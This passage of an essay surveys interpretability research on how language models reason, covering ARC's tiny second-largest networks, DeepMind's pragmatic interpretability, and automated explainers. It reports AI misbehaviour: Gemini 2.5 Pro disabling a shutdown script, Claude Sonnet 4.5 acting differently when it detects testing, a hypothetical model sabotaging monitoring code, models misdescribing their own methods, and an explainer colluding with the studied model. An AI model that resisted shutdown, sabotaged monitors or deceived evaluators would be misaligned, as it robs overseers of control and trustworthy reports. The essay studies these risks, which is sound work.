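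The pass that produces the final answer is a poor place to look for the reasoning, because the model probably copied the answer from its own earlier text. The answer appears twice in that text, and it is unclear whether the second occurrence depends on the check between them. Even the first may only combine the last two sentences of working. The hard part could have been choosing the new approach, or noticing that the old one was failing. Similarly, a detailed account of how the model typed `float("-inf")` after deciding on a bug fix would not explain how it chose that fix.

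A further difficulty is that attribution graphs work backwards through the layers on the assumption that a later layer never affects an earlier one. This is true of an ordinary transformer within a single forward pass but not across passes, because the last layer determines the next token, which the first layer then processes.

Google DeepMind's team thinks that finding the key forward passes may turn out to work "with a bit of fiddling", but it does not yet have a satisfying way to reverse-engineer the computation in its own example. Rai and colleagues also found that components identified in one simple task do not reliably transfer to variations of it. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku reused one addition step in different tasks. Existing accounts do not combine into an explanation of how a model performs a long task, but nobody has shown that they can't.

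### When an explanation would matter

A user who receives a computer-checked proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Ordinary code is different, because a faulty program can pass its tests. The second-largest function, for example, passes when every test number is positive. If the user knew that the model's reasoning had not accounted for negative numbers, they would see that the tests had missed a case.

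Google DeepMind describes a case in which no test of the code could show why a model wrote it. The model inserts a security weakness into software that monitors AI systems, either out of confusion or on purpose. The code is the same in both cases, but a mistake needs a correction, while sabotage calls for a much wider investigation.

The evidence that knowing a model's mechanisms improves predictions is too thin to support the argument that we need an explanation. Huang and colleagues' patching method beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar price questions, but did not always beat the model's confidence. The argument is therefore strongest where the output can't be reliably checked and where the model's reasons matter as well as its answer.

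### A million dollars for explaining code

Martian, an interpretability company, is offering a $1 million prize for research in the field, with a focus on models that write code. It accepts most of a sceptic's criticisms: explanations often fail outside the examples they came from, engineers rarely use them, the successes are narrow, and the methods don't scale to leading models. It goes further on reasoning models, saying that a full understanding of the transformer would reveal "what each sample does, but not how the system thinks".

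Martian's reasons for choosing code are mostly practical. A program has an exact meaning, and running it produces a record of every intermediate value, so researchers can compare what a model represents with the actual value of `second` at that point. Tests can often settle whether the model's answer is right. Martian also calls code generation the largest industrial use of language models, so a method that helped there would have customers. A more theoretical reason is that programming goes from a desired behaviour to code, while interpretability goes from a behaviour to a description of the "program" inside the model, so progress on one might help with the other.

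The company wants studies of realistic work, including debugging with tools and edits across several files. It would count a method as successful only if the method beat simple alternatives such as prompting, further training or a linear probe. Few of the debugging studies described earlier would meet this standard.

Martian has a commercial interest in people believing that these problems are important and solvable, and it says openly that it is building an interpretability company. The survey that defines the interpretability gap lists Martian as an affiliation for six of its authors, including Barez, so the survey and the prize are not independent evidence that the question is important. However, the case for studying code doesn't depend on who makes it, because code has a known execution trace, which most other reasoning tasks lack.

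### Doing without the full explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Its late 2025 summary announces a change to "pragmatic interpretability", which measures progress on proxy tasks. Researchers can test these tasks on today's models, and success at them would suggest progress towards making future models safe. The team changed its approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a linear probe at a safety-related classification task. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025.

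The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. This made safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations for this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), this simple edit worked better than more complex methods.

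Sometimes the team studies a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of math problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown did, it always complied.

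For a suspicious bug fix, pragmatic researchers would accept similar evidence about that one case. They try to establish why a model did a particular thing, not to prove that it is safe in general. This seems the right standard for many practical questions. For example, a theory of how the model compares two numbers would do little to help an engineer find out whether a patch was sabotage.

The approach is weakest when a model hides its reasons. The shutdown experiment worked because Gemini wrote down what was confusing it. One commenter points out that if developers train or select models using a warning signal, they also reward models that avoid producing it. Some people object on grounds of research priorities more than safety, saying engineers should pursue results and leave understanding for later. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford calls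 this a "wait and see" position and says people who hold it should hope somebody else does the analysis in the meantime.

### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the sparse models that count brackets, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In his main analogy, behavioural tests are like print statements, which teach a programmer a little on each run, while a debugger lets the programmer discover several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future systems will differ from today's, so researchers need to know why a safety method works to tell when it will stop working.

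Gao proposes two ways to measure success. One is to write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and check that the model performs as well as before. The other is to show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient under strict interventions. He admits that the strongest measures available "give a score of precisely zero" for every current method, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 circuit for a simple naming task used over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from models trained to be sparse, which weakens the comparison.

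A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could reach the goal, because models absorb more detail from the world than one person can hold. Gao could reply that a person only needs to look up the detail relevant to each question, but that person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The backup heads described by Heimersheim and Nanda make this hard, since a component that looks irrelevant can take over when another fails. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". The objection seems right about complete understanding of a large model. It is weaker against a complete account of one task, and there is now a good test of how difficult such an account is to produce.

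### Second-largest in 432 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The networks in one family find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, meaning they process one number at a time and carry a short vector from one step to the next, much as the Python loop carries `first` and `second`.

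| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | nearly 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC requires an explanation to predict a network's accuracy from its parameters, without running it on examples. For the smallest network, the analysis predicted an error about once in 13,000 lists, close to the measured rate. Random testing would need tens of thousands of lists to be as precise. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random testing with the same amount of computation.

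The researchers did work out part of that network. Two of its 16 neurons, here called *a* and *b*, start at 0 and change with each new number *x* approximately as follows:

$$a_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After each step, *a* is the largest number before the latest one, and *b* is the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is `first`. Both start at 0 and stay there if every number is negative, which is the same bug as in the Python function. The bug rarely matters here because ARC's random numbers are as likely to be positive as negative, so all ten are negative in only about one in 1,024 lists.

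The researchers could also describe three more neurons. Two track the largest number with one recent item left out, and the third tracks how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Leaving items out suggests a different algorithm from the loop's. For [7, 3, 5], leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 5, 7 and 7, and the smallest of these is the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that uses all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of the eleven still undescribed have too many connections for this kind of analysis. One reader later closely fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The formula describes the neurons at the level of variables, but the reader could only partly explain how the parameters produce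 those activations.

ARC's standard is much stricter than most uses of an explanation require, and a large model with spare capacity might represent these quantities more cleanly than a small one. But language models can do this task easily, so a complete account of a language model would have to cover something like it. ARC can describe five neurons but still can't predict how often the whole network is right, which is a small example of the problem of combining partial accounts.

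### Many mechanisms under one name

The question might also be badly posed, because reasoning may not have a single mechanism. "Reasoning" describes what a model achieves, and quite different processes could achieve it. Hoveyda (2025) asks whether different kinds of reasoning share mechanisms or rely on distinct subsystems, and Pan and colleagues conclude that even multi-step reasoning that a model doesn't write out is "not a monolithic capability".

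*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) gives direct evidence that models can solve the same problems by different methods. Researchers trained five versions of the same small network on problems about finding what can be reached in a graph. All five did well on problems like those in training. Three had learned shortcuts based on the graph's local structure, including the one trained on written step-by-step proofs. The other two, which passed information between steps as vectors instead of words, had learned to search outwards from the starting point. Only these two also did well on problems that needed more steps. Jia and Mu cite work showing that a single model can mix methods, running a shortcut and a step-by-step procedure in parallel and merging them in its later layers.

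People who hold this view should be satisfied with a catalogue of which mechanism a model uses on each kind of problem and what determines which one it uses. Eberle and colleagues propose a version of this, in which researchers would identify basic operations and the ways models combine them. They would start with tasks such as graph search, for which computer scientists already know the possible algorithms and can say what each would look like inside a model.

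Explanation is still just as useful when there are many mechanisms. The five networks looked alike on familiar problems, but a researcher who knew their mechanisms would have known which ones would fail on longer problems. In debugging, a model might spot a missing colon and a wrong starting value by different means. If so, an explanation of how it spots the missing colon would mislead anyone who relied on it to understand how the model spots the wrong value.

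### Letting AI do the explaining

AI systems might do this work if it is too slow for people. Google DeepMind's team thinks researchers will have to automate interpretability as models grow, and is especially interested in agents that run their own experiments and in models that translate activations into sentences. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped in April 2025 for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Automation is probably the most plausible way to explain a session of 36,000 tokens, because no team could trace it by hand.

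A simpler version trains a model to explain itself. Barez and colleagues note that anyone could then get an explanation by asking, without access to the model's activations. But a model can give a plausible account of a method it did not use, as Haiku did when it described carrying the 1, and its account can change with the wording of the question. A capable model might also mislead people deliberately. Barez and colleagues would therefore test each report by intervention. If a model accurately reports that it found a bug by noticing the starting value, changing its internal representation of that value should change the diagnosis. They cite studies in which special training made such reports more accurate.

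An automated explainer would succeed if it could take a bug fix nobody had analysed, identify the computations behind it, and predict which altered programs the model would get wrong. People would not have to discover the explanation themselves, but it is less clear whether they would have to understand it. ARC is looking for a method that uses a network's structure algorithmically, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

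The explainer would itself be a model whose reasoning nobody understands. Google DeepMind's team also considers the risk that the explainer will collude with the model under study, and suggests using weaker, better-trusted models on narrow tasks. Mathematicians could accept a 17-million-line proof because a computer checked every step. Researchers can test individual claims about a network by intervening on it, but they have no comparable way to check a whole explanation. ARC's accuracy estimates are meant to provide one, but so far they work only on networks with a few dozen parameters.
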